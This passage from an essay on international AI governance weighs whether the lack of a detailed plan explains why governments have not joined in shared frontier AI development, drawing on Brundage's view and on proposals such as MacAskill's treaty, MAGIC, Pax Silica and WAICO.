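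Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who favours merging the existing frontier efforts, has a more hopeful explanation, which is that nobody has yet worked out a detailed plan. The proposals do have large gaps. MacAskill's draft treaty has no exit clause, and neither his plan nor MAGIC makes clear what a country would pay, what it would receive, or what would happen if it left.

Governments don't always wait for a detailed plan, though. The first Pax Silica members signed a statement of principles without any mechanism for carrying them out. China went from proposing WAICO to a signed treaty in less than a year, and the organisation's leadership was still undecided after the signing ceremony. A government that wants an institution can have the details written before or after it signs. The lack of a detailed plan for joint development may therefore be a result of low interest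 as much as a cause of it.

Brundage's explanation is more persuasive for high-stakes commitments than for low-stakes ones. Kazakhstan could join WAICO without studying its budget because little was at stake. But no American president could pool companies worth trillions of dollars on the basis of a few principles, and no Dutch government could commit ASML's machines that way. The lack of a plan is therefore enough to prevent a shared project even if governments would otherwise want one, but writing the plan would not make them want it. A government could test how much the plan matters by paying lawyers, engineers and accountants for a year to write a complete one, which would cost far less than a single training run. If the US government read the result and still declined, the most likely reason would be that it expects to do better alone.
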